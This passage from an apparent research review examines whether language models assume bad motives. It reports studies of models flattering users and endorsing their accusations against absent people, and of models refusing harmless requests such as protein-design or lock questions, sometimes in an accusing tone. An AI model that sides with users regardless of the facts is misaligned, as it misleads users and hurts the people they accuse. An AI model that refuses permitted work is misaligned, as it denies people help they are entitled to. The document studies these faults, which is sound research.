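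A separate comparison supports the conclusion better. Fong and colleagues gave the models the final request with or without the earlier conversation, and the models were more certain when they had the conversation. They also judged the other person's attitude to the user more positively, so the added certainty was not mainly in suspicious readings.

The readings varied with the user's situation, though. Llama-3.3-70B's explanations were negative towards the user 24 per cent of the time when the user still felt unsettled, but only 5 per cent of the time when the user needed a clear answer.

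### How often models leave the question open

In March 2025, Yuan and colleagues collected 72 answers from GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash about unclear situations in romance, teaching, work and friendship. These models are now old. Only 9 answers kept the ambiguity open, meaning that they admitted uncertainty, did not settle on one reading and gave no advice that assumed one.

This standard is strict. Yuan and colleagues judged that 63 answers gave advice that assumed a particular reading, but only 29 answers settled on a single account of what had happened. For example, when a friend hadn't repaid a loan, Gemini recommended a direct but gentle conversation. The researchers took this to assume that the friend had forgotten or felt awkward, but it could be good advice even if the friend was avoiding payment.

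Of the 29 answers that settled on one explanation, 20 extended the user's reading and 9 replaced it with another. Models extended the user's reading more often in first-person accounts than in third-person ones, but the gap may be due to chance or to the prompts' wording. One first-person prompt about a cold supervisor ended with "Am I overthinking this?", whereas a similar third-person prompt about a teacher included the question "What might be going on?", which gives a model less to agree with. The first author did all the coding, and the paper reports no check by a second coder.

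The models also agreed with readings that weren't suspicious. They agreed most often in the romantic situations, in 10 of 18 answers. In one of these situations, a date laughed all evening but left without mentioning another meeting, and Gemini took the laughter as a sign of interest.

### Siding with the user in a quarrel

There is stronger evidence that models take the user's side in conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged that these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases, on average.

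Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how such support affects those who receive it. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either tended to take their side or did not. The table compares participants who received support with those who did not.

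| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to apologise or repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's warmth | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, varying whether the reply seemed human | +43% | −21% |
| Conversation about a real conflict | +25% | −10% |

In the real conflicts, the effects were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Neither a warmer style nor telling participants that a person had written the reply made a significant difference to either outcome. Every group received advice, so part of the effect may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from support making them less willing.

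These outcomes concern the participants' own conduct, not the other person's motives. A model can tell users they were right without accusing anyone, but it may also leave a user's accusation unchallenged. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint of the same title that the supportive model mentioned the other person, and that person's perspective, less often. A user who already suspected malice would then hear fewer alternative explanations.

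A user's question can also contain an accusation. Someone who asks how to approach a difficult co-worker has already decided that the co-worker is difficult. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that eight models accepted the assumptions behind requests for advice in 90 per cent of answers, compared with 60 per cent for people. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash 2,400 prompts about romantic problems and followed each answer with a question such as "Are you sure?". Both models accepted the user's premises more often in the second answer.

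### How agreement can look like a hostile prior

Suppose Dan tells an assistant that Priya left his name off their report to humiliate him. Even an assistant that usually interprets people's motives charitably might agree, if its training had made it tend to agree with users. The hostile reading would then come from Dan, and the assistant would also have agreed if he had said that Priya probably forgot.

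Training a model to be warm can have this effect. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user stated a mistaken belief.

When models agree with users, they could also make absent people look worse on average, even if users were as often trusting as suspicious. *The Moral Cost of Agreement* reports that models moved more consistently towards users' negative moral ratings than towards strongly positive ones. If the same is true of judgements about motives, models will agree more with suspicious users than with trusting ones.

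A researcher can separate agreement with the narrator from a hostile prior by having Priya and Dan each tell the same event and asking the model each time how likely it is that Priya meant to hurt Dan. Dan's opinion should also vary, because a model might be suspicious only of people who aren't in the conversation. The table shows how each tendency would affect the model's rating of Priya's malice.

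| Tendency of the model | Dan suspects malice | Dan thinks Priya forgot | Priya tells it and gives no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects malice from everyone | High | High | High |
| Agrees with the user | High | Low | Low |
| Suspects whoever is absent | High | High | Low |

The version in which Dan thinks Priya forgot is needed to distinguish suspicion of absent people from agreement with the narrator. Priya's version also must not add evidence, such as a template that deleted Dan's name, since that would give the model a good reason to change its rating.

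The ratings can also show how strong each influence is. Suppose a model rates Priya's malice 4 out of 6 when a suspicious Dan tells the story and 2 when Priya does. If the two accounts shift the rating equally in opposite directions, the model's own reading is 3, and each account shifts it by one point. The researcher can check that 3 against the model's rating of a neutral version, then compare the neutral rating with people's to look for a hostile bias.

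### What two-sided tests have found

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) always showed the model both accounts, so the evidence stayed the same. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about when to wash up, and changed only which account was labeled "my side" and which came first. The model then had to choose a side.

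GPT-4.1 and the small Qwen2.5-7B both favoured the user on average. Labelling an account as the user's raised GPT-4.1's log-odds of siding with it by 9.3, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000. Qwen's log-odds rose by 16.1, and it favoured the user in all 60 disputes, whereas GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them. The facts were identical, so the label must have caused the change. But the experiment measured only which side each model took, so it doesn't show that either model attributed malice to the other person.

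Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested newer models on 1,000 Reddit quarrels. Each quarrel came in two versions, the original post and a rewrite from the other person's point of view, and the models had to say whether the teller was at fault. The table shows how often the models cleared both tellers in May 2026, in the consumer apps and through the programming interfaces that developers use.

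| Model | Consumer app | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.9% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 22.1% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.0% | 82.3% |

Three of the four models found both tellers blameless more often in the app than through the programming interface. Apps often add their own instructions to the model, but Klem and Peters couldn't determine what caused the differences. Most research on models' agreement with users relies on programming interfaces, so its results may not match the answers the public gets in apps.

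A model that finds neither teller at fault might side with whoever is speaking, or it might be lenient with everyone. A lenient model would not blame the absent person either, so these percentages cannot be used as rates of hostile attribution. Asking the model about both people each time would distinguish the two explanations.

In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang checked rewritten posts from the same benchmark and found that 52 per cent had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate at which models sided with both tellers by 13 percentage points, but the rate remained substantial.

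### When the charitable reading is wrong

Sometimes the user's suspicion is right. A partner who keeps forgetting to pass on messages from the user's friends may be trying to isolate the user. To take invented numbers, suppose the chance of this motive is 5 per cent before any message goes missing, and a missing message is three times as likely with the motive as without it. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to 14 per cent after one missing message and 81 per cent after four.

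If a user mentions each missing message in a new conversation, an assistant could reasonably reassure them four times and miss the pattern. But the calculation assumes that each missing message is separate evidence. If the partner is forgetful, four missing messages are much weaker evidence of intent, so the assistant should ask whether messages from other people go missing too.

Models' advice to people in bad relationships can be too mild. *Social Sycophancy*, by Cheng and colleagues, compared answers to 3,027 requests for advice. Models suggested only coping, reflection or talking in 53 per cent of their answers, while people did so in 17 per cent. One user wrote that everything their boyfriend said felt like a lie. A person advised ending the relationship because the boyfriend had stolen the user's medication, whereas GPT-4o suggested open communication and professional help. Theft of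 medication is a serious warning sign. But the gap between 53 and 17 per cent doesn't show how often the models were wrong, because people who give advice online may be too quick to recommend a break-up.

An assistant can also talk users out of a justified worry. In Yuan and colleagues' study, a student feared that a teacher had a low opinion of them, and Claude replied that the student was "probably reading too much into it". Claude couldn't have known this from the prompt. If the student was right, they would learn from this reply to distrust their own judgement.

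Users who disclose a mental health problem may be especially likely to get such reassurance. In Fong and colleagues' study, when users asked for a clear answer, 6.5 per cent of explanations were negative towards users who had disclosed nothing, compared with 4.1 per cent for those who mentioned depression and 3.3 per cent for social anxiety. Reassurance may help someone who tends to expect rejection, but a depressed person's suspicion can still be correct, and mistreatment may have contributed to the depression.

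Attempts to stop models from siding with users could make this error more common. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour, it became biased against the user. A model might then doubt a mistreated user more than it would doubt a stranger describing the same events.

In everyday misunderstandings, asking the other person may be better than speculating about their motives. *ASIDE* (2026), a paper on couples in conflict, cites 25 experiments in which people understood someone better after getting that person's account, but not after trying to imagine it. Dan can ask Priya for her reasons, which an assistant can only imagine. This advice could endanger a user who is afraid of their partner, so an assistant should first find out what else has happened and whether the user feels safe.

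## When assistants assume bad intent in their users

In the tests so far, models judged a character in a story or someone the user complained about. An assistant also has to work out what the user wants, often from a single message. Suppose someone asks how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key, and the assistant refuses. The user may feel accused of theft, but a hostile attribution is only one of at least three possible explanations for the refusal.

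### Suspicion, wording or policy

The assistant may have concluded that this user probably wants to steal something, or it may have reacted only to the wording. Developers train models on examples of refusing dangerous requests, and a model can learn to refuse anything with similar wording without forming any view of the sender, much as a spam filter blocks a pharmacist's email about Viagra. Or the assistant may apply one policy to everybody who might send the message, without suspecting this user in particular.

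A researcher can try to tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Test | Suspicion of the user | Reaction to wording | Policy for all senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user adds believable evidence of owning the cabinet | Fewer refusals | Little change | Little change, unless the policy allows exceptions |
| The user asks for the same thing in less alarming words | Little change | Fewer refusals | Little change |
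| The researcher asks the model what share of senders mean harm | Estimate too high | Realistic estimate | Realistic estimate |

The last test is the most direct, but a model's estimate may not be what caused its refusal. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) has a design that could help check this. A model predicts whether it would refuse a request and rates the request's harm from 1 to 5, then receives the same request in a new conversation. The 300 requests range from safe educational questions to clearly harmful ones, and each has two paraphrases. A model that rates a request as harmless but still refuses it is probably reacting to wording or following a rule. However, the model rates only the request, so a test of hostile attribution would need another question about the sender.

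Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The refusals disappeared in 263 cases, so the topic alone had not caused them. This result fits a policy based on what people could do with the answer. It also fits suspicion of the user, because someone who only wants an explanation may seem less likely to mean harm.

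### What developers tell their models to assume

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a long description of the character it wants them to have. In the January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want. They write that the risks of too much caution are "just as real" to Anthropic as the risks of causing harm, and they list assuming bad intent on thin evidence as one fault of an overcautious assistant.

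Claude usually can't check who is writing, so Askell and colleagues suggest that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best for the whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million could do harm with the answer. Others are fine to answer even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer can do little damage. The refusal threshold in the section on bias follows the same reasoning, but for one person instead of a group.

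The crowd asking about the filing cabinet would include people who have lost a key, office managers clearing out old furniture, novelists and a few thieves. Since an answer would help most of them and do little harm, Claude should answer. If the same exercise led Claude to refuse some other request, the refusal would not be a judgment of the person who asked.

Imagining everyone who might send a message doesn't keep suspicion out entirely, because Claude has to estimate who those people are. A model that imagined 300 thieves among 1,000 senders, when there were only three, would refuse too often even if it followed the instructions exactly. So a hostile prior about people could affect an assistant's behaviour through a policy meant to be impersonal.

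OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour as the Model Spec. In the first version, from 2024, OpenAI told models to "assume best intentions from the user or developer" by default, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, and to ask clarifying questions when necessary. A later version has a section called "Stay in bounds", which OpenAI meant to cover every reason for refusing a request. A complete list leaves models less room to refuse on a vague suspicion.

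Rules like these describe what a company wants, and training may not achieve it. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

### How often current models refuse harmless requests

In August 2026, Jordan gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. The models were Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-5 mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the models refused between 0.4 and 2.8 per cent. On FalseReject, another set of harmless prompts, they refused between 15.2 and 45.2 per cent.

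The same six models thus appear to over-refuse very rarely on one test and often on the other. XSTest dates from 2023, so developers have had years to correct the mistakes it reveals, and a low score is now weak evidence of how a model handles less familiar prompts. Such tests deliberately use prompts that are likely to cause refusals, so the higher figures don't mean that models refuse a third of ordinary requests.

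Some of these refusals come from classifiers, separate programs that companies run to screen messages and that can block them. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of difficult harmless prompts, such a classifier accounted for 73.7 per cent of Opus 5's over-refusals, so those refusals did not depend on how Opus 5 itself judged the users.

Over-refusal can be much more common in a specialised field. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on requests for help with protein design. It used 47 sets of three prompts, and the prompts in each set described the same task with different target proteins. The benign target was a human protein with no biosecurity warnings, the borderline target came from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use target was a toxin or came from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Every model received each prompt five times. The table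 shows refusals for seven of the models.

| Model | Benign target | Dual-use target |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

The prompts contain no information about the user except the task, so the differences between the columns come from the target. Grok 4.20 distinguished the targets best. Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything. A model might do this if it distrusted anyone who asked about protein design, or if it reacted to the field's vocabulary, but a policy that considered how dangerous each protein is would not produce that pattern.

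Weidener and colleagues suspect that a filter explains the Claude models' refusals. Of 2,223 refusals by four Claude models, 2,218 were labeled as citing a safety policy. Changing the general instructions at the start of the conversation moved the refusal rates of two Claude models by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other companies. Refusal rates that hardly respond to context suggest a fixed filter rather than a judgment about each user.

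Policy and wording can also jointly cause refusals. A company may decide on good grounds to block a dangerous kind of request, then use a classifier that can't reliably recognise such requests. Something like this may have happened between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Refusals for benign targets more than doubled, but refusals for dual-use targets were already at 100 per cent, so the extra refusals brought no measurable gain in catching dangerous requests.

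### What a model represents when it refuses

A model's behaviour doesn't reliably show how it assessed a prompt, so some researchers have examined its activations. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on three models with seven or eight billion parameters to separate 100 malicious prompts from 100 ordinary ones, then applied the probes to 100 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. The probes classified the harmless prompts much like the malicious ones, and the activations for these two groups overlapped.

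This overlap makes over-refusal hard to train away. When developers train a model to refuse malicious prompts, it also starts to refuse harmless prompts that produce similar activations. Zhang and colleagues report that one defence cut the success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B to about 5 per cent, but that the model then refused 76 per cent of the harmless prompts in their over-refusal test.

The probe's results do not establish that the models mistake these users for criminals, because the malicious and ordinary prompts differed in subject as well as in malice. The ordinary prompts came from a general collection of instructions, and Zhang and colleagues had removed any that might cause over-refusal. A probe that had learned only to detect dangerous-sounding subjects would also have grouped a harmless question about poison with a malicious one.

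The position at which researchers read the activations also matters. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, read them in versions of Llama and Qwen at the last token of the user's message and at the end of the whole input, after the markers that close the user's turn. When the models refused harmless requests, the activations at the end of the message were closer to those for other harmless requests, but by the end of the input they were closer to those for refused requests. The models seem to have represented these requests as harmless and refused them anyway.

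Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing the models' activations. They added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. When they pushed the activations towards the pattern for harmful requests, the models changed their answer from no to yes. When they pushed them towards the pattern for refusal, the models mostly still answered no, although the same change made them refuse harmless requests that didn't include the question.

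The two studies may therefore be compatible. Zhang and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the input, which is probably where Zhao and colleagues found signals of refusal rather than harm. Their probes may have detected that the model was about to refuse. If so, the overlap would not be evidence that the model thought the request was harmful. All of these models are small and from 2025 or earlier, so the largest current models may work differently.

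People can also make harmful requests without meaning harm. A worried parent may ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, though someone else could use the answer to hurt people. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring what a model believes about the user. They gave three models about 58,000 conversations and prompts and asked multiple-choice questions about each user, such as whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. They then used the models' activations to learn a compact summary that could reproduce the models' answers.

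In this summary, the models rated the average user as benign with a confidence of 0.98, and their confidence was much lower for the user's sex, income and continent. This is evidence against the idea that models start from a hostile view of their users, although the average depends partly on which conversations Holmov and colleagues chose.

The user's apparent intent also affected refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the model placed the user on the scale from adversarial to benign predicted with 88 per cent accuracy whether it would refuse a prompt from a set of forbidden questions. When Holmov and colleagues altered the activations to make the user appear more benign, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98 to 62 per cent. Changing the user's apparent sex had no more effect than a random change of the same size. At least one model's refusals therefore depend partly on how benign the user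 appears, so misjudging a user as adversarial could plausibly cause an unwarranted refusal.

It is less clear how such a suspicion might arise. The direction for adversarial intent was almost the same as the directions for a hostile manner, distrust of AI and impatience with its errors, so the models may represent a rude or sceptical user as similar to a malicious one. Holmov and colleagues did not test whether the models refuse harmless requests more often when the user is curt, though this would be easy to do. The overlap also makes their result harder to interpret, because changing the user's apparent intent probably changed the user's apparent manner as well.

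### OpenSafeIntent: one task, three intentions

To see whether a model responds to intent, a researcher needs requests that differ in intent and in little else. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, built 115 such sets. Each contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, where dual-use means that the request has plausible good and bad purposes. An invented set might look like this:

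- **Benign:** "I've lost the key to my filing cabinet. How can I open it without ruining the lock?"
- **Dual-use:** "How can I open a locked filing cabinet without ruining the lock?"
- **Malicious:** "How can I open my colleague's filing cabinet without leaving any sign that I did?"

Each set has seven prompts, four of which are paraphrases of the dual-use version, for a total of 805 prompts. The sets cover seven kinds of harm, such as fraud and misuse of private data, and six kinds of help, such as explaining, planning and troubleshooting.

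Two language models did most of the work. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them:

1. Both models summarised unsafe prompts from an existing collection, leaving out the operational details, and classified the kind of harm and the kind of help. Uppaal and colleagues kept the summaries on which the two classifications agreed, and GPT-5.4 added more where a combination was rare.
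2. GPT-5.4 turned each summary into a neutral task and wrote the three versions, keeping them equally specific and complex.
3. Claude judged the intent of every prompt. GPT-5.4 often made the dual-use version too innocent or too sinister, and rewrote any prompt that Claude judged wrong. Sets that still failed were discarded by the pipeline.
4. Claude checked that the three versions matched, and a similarity score removed near-duplicates.
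5. Four computer science students reviewed the sets. They agreed that the three versions shared a topic in every case and that the dual-use prompt was really ambiguous in 97.8 per cent of cases.

An automatic grader scores each answer for safety (0 or 1) and helpfulness (0 to 1). An answer's utility is the product of the two scores, so an unsafe answer has zero utility however helpful it is. A model passes a set on safety only if its answers to all three versions are safe.

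Across 20 models, Uppaal and colleagues found so few refusals of dual-use prompts that they left refusals out of their comparison of answer types. Models that habitually assumed the worst of users would refuse many of these prompts. When a model answered both the benign and dual-use versions safely, average utility was only 0.04 lower for the dual-use version. Models more often failed by helping too much. On average, they gave only unsafe answers to 21 per cent of the groups of dual-use paraphrases.

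Another 25 per cent of the groups received a mixture of safe and unsafe answers. The prompts in each group differed only in wording, which may explain some of the variation, but some could be chance because most of the models ran at settings that let the answer to an identical prompt vary. Repeating each prompt several times would show how much of the variation comes from the paraphrasing.

Uppaal and colleagues also asked why models gave unsafe answers to dual-use prompts. They showed each model the prompt again, without its earlier answer, and asked whether the right response was a full answer, a limited answer or a refusal. A model that chose a full answer had failed to notice the risk, while one that chose a limited answer or a refusal could recognise the risk but had not acted on it. Both failures were common, and GPT-5.4 mostly failed to act on risks it could recognise. The same method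 would work for over-refusal. If a model refuses the filing-cabinet question but chooses a full answer when asked for the right response, it probably didn't refuse out of considered suspicion.

The test doesn't measure what a model believes about the sender. In the benign and malicious versions, the text indicates the intent, so a model can do well by taking people at their word. The dual-use version resembles an ambiguous vignette, but the models only had to respond to it, not judge how likely the sender was to mean harm.

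OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) provides some evidence on this. It uses a reasoning model to sort prompts into the same three categories, judging intent from the prompt alone. The paper calls intent "relatively subjective" and reports that the classifier leaned towards caution, labelling some arguably dual-use prompts malicious. The model therefore attributed malice more readily than the researchers thought right, but their instructions may have caused this, so it need not reflect what the model expects of people.

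### When the refusal itself sounds like an accusation

A model can also convey a low opinion of the user through how it words a refusal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the refusals. Seventy per cent gave the reason that the request was wrong, for example because it was harmful or illegal. Another 23 per cent gave no reason, 6 per cent cited the company's rules and 1 per cent cited a lack of ability.

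Li and colleagues also counted how often a refusal presented the request, or the intent behind it, as wrong. A refusal counted if it called a request inappropriate because of its sexual content, but not if it only mentioned that content. The percentages in the table are shares of each model's refusals.

| Model | Justified by wrongness | Presents request or intent as wrong | Apologises |
|---|---|---|---|
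| GPT-4o | 8% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-5.3 | 87% | 61% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 78% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 82% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 91% | 4% |

GPT-4o usually apologised and gave no reason. OpenAI's later models apologised less and were more judgemental. Anthropic's models were already judgemental in early 2024, but they too stopped apologising.

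These figures describe the tone of refusals. All the prompts were harmful, so a model that called a request wrong had not necessarily misread the user. The measure also combines statements that condemn an act, such as "That would be illegal", with statements that attribute a motive, such as "You are trying to cheat her". The first kind does not imply bad intent, because the user might not have known the law. The share of refusals that attributed bad intent must therefore be lower than the figures in the table, perhaps much lower.

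Sympathetic wording can also imply bad intent. Li and colleagues found that some refusals of violent requests urged the user to seek help for thoughts of harming others, which the user had not mentioned. A thriller writer might find this more insulting than a plain refusal. Around 40 per cent of refusals about suicide and self-harm presented the request or intent as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude.

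If models use the same wording when they refuse harmless requests, innocent users will feel accused even when a filter or general policy caused the refusal. Some people who turned to chatbots for emotional support describe this feeling. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

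One user told a chatbot that alcohol affected them more as they got older. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that they should speak to a doctor. The user felt that the system was no longer on their side and began to worry about what it would do with the information. Another user was thinking about the ritual use of a prayer when the chatbot said it couldn't break curses. The user hadn't asked it to and felt insulted. A third felt ashamed when a chatbot told them that a subject was inappropriate.

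Tang and colleagues say such users felt that the system had miscast them as risky or malicious. Their accounts are good evidence of how a refusal can feel, but weaker evidence of what the model inferred. A refusal to give medical advice isn't an accusation, and most likely every user who mentioned alcohol and tiredness would have received something similar. The refusal came without an explanation, so the user had to guess at the reason. The interviews covered only six users, so they also can't show how common the feeling is. In the survey, users rated the psychological effect of example refusals at 3.64 on average on a seven-point scale, just on the harmful side of the midpoint. Professionals rated it at 4.07.

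Several interviewees wanted the assistant to ask what the user meant before refusing. One professional discussed a case where a user asked a chatbot where to find methamphetamine. She understood why the chatbot declined, but in a clinic she would have asked what the person hoped to get from the drug. A question like that would help most when the assistant has misunderstood the user or reacted to a word. It would help less when the answer could do great harm, because a dishonest user can invent a good reason and the assistant usually can't check it.

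## How human writing portrays motives

According to the inheritance argument, models learn to suspect people because hostile motives are more common in writing than in life. The idea is plausible. A child's deliberate shove may end up in a school report, an angry email and a parent's blog post, while probably nobody writes about an accidental bump. A reader who knew playgrounds only from written accounts might conclude that most collisions are deliberate.

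### Reporting bias

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme illustrated it with word counts from about a trillion words of web text.

| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| laughed | 3,904,519 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
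| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

Taken literally, these counts would mean that people murder four times as often as they breathe, and are late 15 times as often as they are on time. Gordon and Van Durme explain that writers leave out what readers already know and favour what readers will find interesting. Even unusual facts go unmentioned if they are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's arm. An accidental bump is both unsurprising and trivial, so writers are unlikely to mention it.

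Writers also rarely state ordinary motives, such as wanting food or information. They seldom explain that a woman went into a bakery because she wanted bread. The motives they do state may therefore be unusual, but an unusual motive can be heroic as well as hostile.

Reporting bias sometimes favours good news. "Won the race" appears more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. The bias also differs between genres, since sports pages and crime pages leave out different things. Knowing that reporting bias exists is therefore not enough to determine whether hostile motives are over-represented.

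A careful reader can partly correct for reporting bias by noticing what a sentence implies is normal. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, "he actually did it on purpose" implies that people usually don't do it on purpose, and a complaint that a colleague didn't even say hello implies that colleagues normally do. Such a reader could learn from many complaints about rudeness that most people are polite.

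### Whether language models correct for it

Early models did not correct well for reporting bias. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, had three models complete sentences such as "The person is …" and compared the results with how often things happen to people in the United States. BERT's most likely completion was "killed", and RoBERTa overestimated how often people are murdered or arrested. The models were slightly further from the real frequencies than web word counts were, scoring between 3.08 and 3.77 compared with 2.94, where 0 is a perfect match. The prompts may partly explain this, because "The person is" sounds more like a police report than ordinary conversation.

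*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes a related weakness. The models tested were worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones than at recognising impossible ones. One possible reason is that people write a lot about unlikely events but almost nothing about impossible ones.

Larger models did much better than small ones at naming the typical colour of everyday objects, which writers often leave out. Writers mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, for example, because readers already assume that bananas are yellow. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on this task. For objects with only one typical colour, picking the colour that most often appears beside the object's name in books gave the right answer 44 per cent of the time, and small models did no better. After seeing five examples,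 the largest version of GPT-3 was right 82 per cent of the time and the largest version of PaLM 81 per cent.

More recent results show that size does not always help. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that process both images and text. People who caption photographs seldom say how many objects there are or which one is on the left. In one very large collection of web captions, only about 0.1 per cent described the position of something in the picture. Open models scored an average of 54 percentage points below people on questions about position, number, time order and what a picture does not show. More data and larger models did not close the gap by themselves, but captions whose writers were told to include such details helped.

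Larger models can reflect how often things appear in their training text more closely than smaller models do. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), then asked two models which of two names was more popular. The models' rankings correlated with the counts at .74 for the smaller model and .80 for the larger one.

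Following the counts was mostly sensible here, because the counts also correlated at .76 with visits to Wikipedia pages. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow the training text more closely than they follow real popularity. But their figures don't establish this, because they report how well the judgements and the Wikipedia visits each correlate with the counts, not how well they correlate with each other.

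These studies suggest that a model can correct for reporting bias if its training text contains the missing information somewhere. Innocent motives are probably easier to learn than the positions of objects in photographs, because people do write "sorry, I didn't see you" and "it turned out she had the wrong day", even if they seldom write about an uneventful bump. That comparison is only a guess, since none of the studies tested motives.

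### Where hostile motives may be over-represented

News about death provides the clearest evidence that writing favours hostile motives. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* compares causes of death in the United States in 2023 with coverage by the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. It includes the 12 leading causes, plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism.

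*What do we die of?* (2025), an article in the Catalan newspaper Ara, reports that heart disease caused 29 per cent of deaths but received 4.1 per cent of the New York Times's coverage of death, and that homicide caused less than 1 per cent of deaths but received 52 per cent of the coverage on Fox News. According to a chart published by Voronoi, a data-graphics site, homicide's share of New York Times coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times.

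This is a very large distortion, but it concerns causes of death, and some of those, such as heart disease, involve no motive. Comparing homicides with accidental deaths that another person caused, such as fatal road crashes, would suit our question better. A model trained on too much text about murder might also overestimate how common murder is and still learn, correctly, that friends who miss lunch have usually forgotten.

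Publishers also have a reason to prefer negative headlines. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 experiments in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the share of readers who clicked by 2.3 per cent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. The average headline attracted clicks from 1.39 per cent of those who saw it, so one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42 per cent.

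The effect is reliable but small, and most of the negative words were unrelated to motives. The most common were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". Clicks also affect a model's training text only if they lead people to write or copy more articles of the same kind.

On social media, anger at other groups often includes a claim about motive, such as "they want to ruin this country". It is harder to say how much of the text is hostile. Lee and colleagues found that severely toxic comments come from a small minority of Reddit accounts, but those accounts can still write a great deal. Toxic language also differs from hostile claims about motive, since someone can insult a politician's hair without mentioning motives, or accuse a neighbour of malice without using toxic language.

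Advice forums select for conflict more obviously, since people ask Reddit whether they were wrong in a quarrel and rarely post about getting along. But other users often reply that the other person probably meant well or that the poster was at fault, as they did with the poster in the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues gave to models. Training on whole threads therefore exposes a model to hostile readings together with corrections of them.

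Fiction depends on people wanting things, and a death in a crime novel is seldom an accident. But crime novels also contain many suspects with innocent explanations, and a romantic comedy may depend on an apparent snub that was caused by a lost letter. Whether fiction as a whole favours hostile motives depends on which of these plots are more common in the books that developers use to train models.

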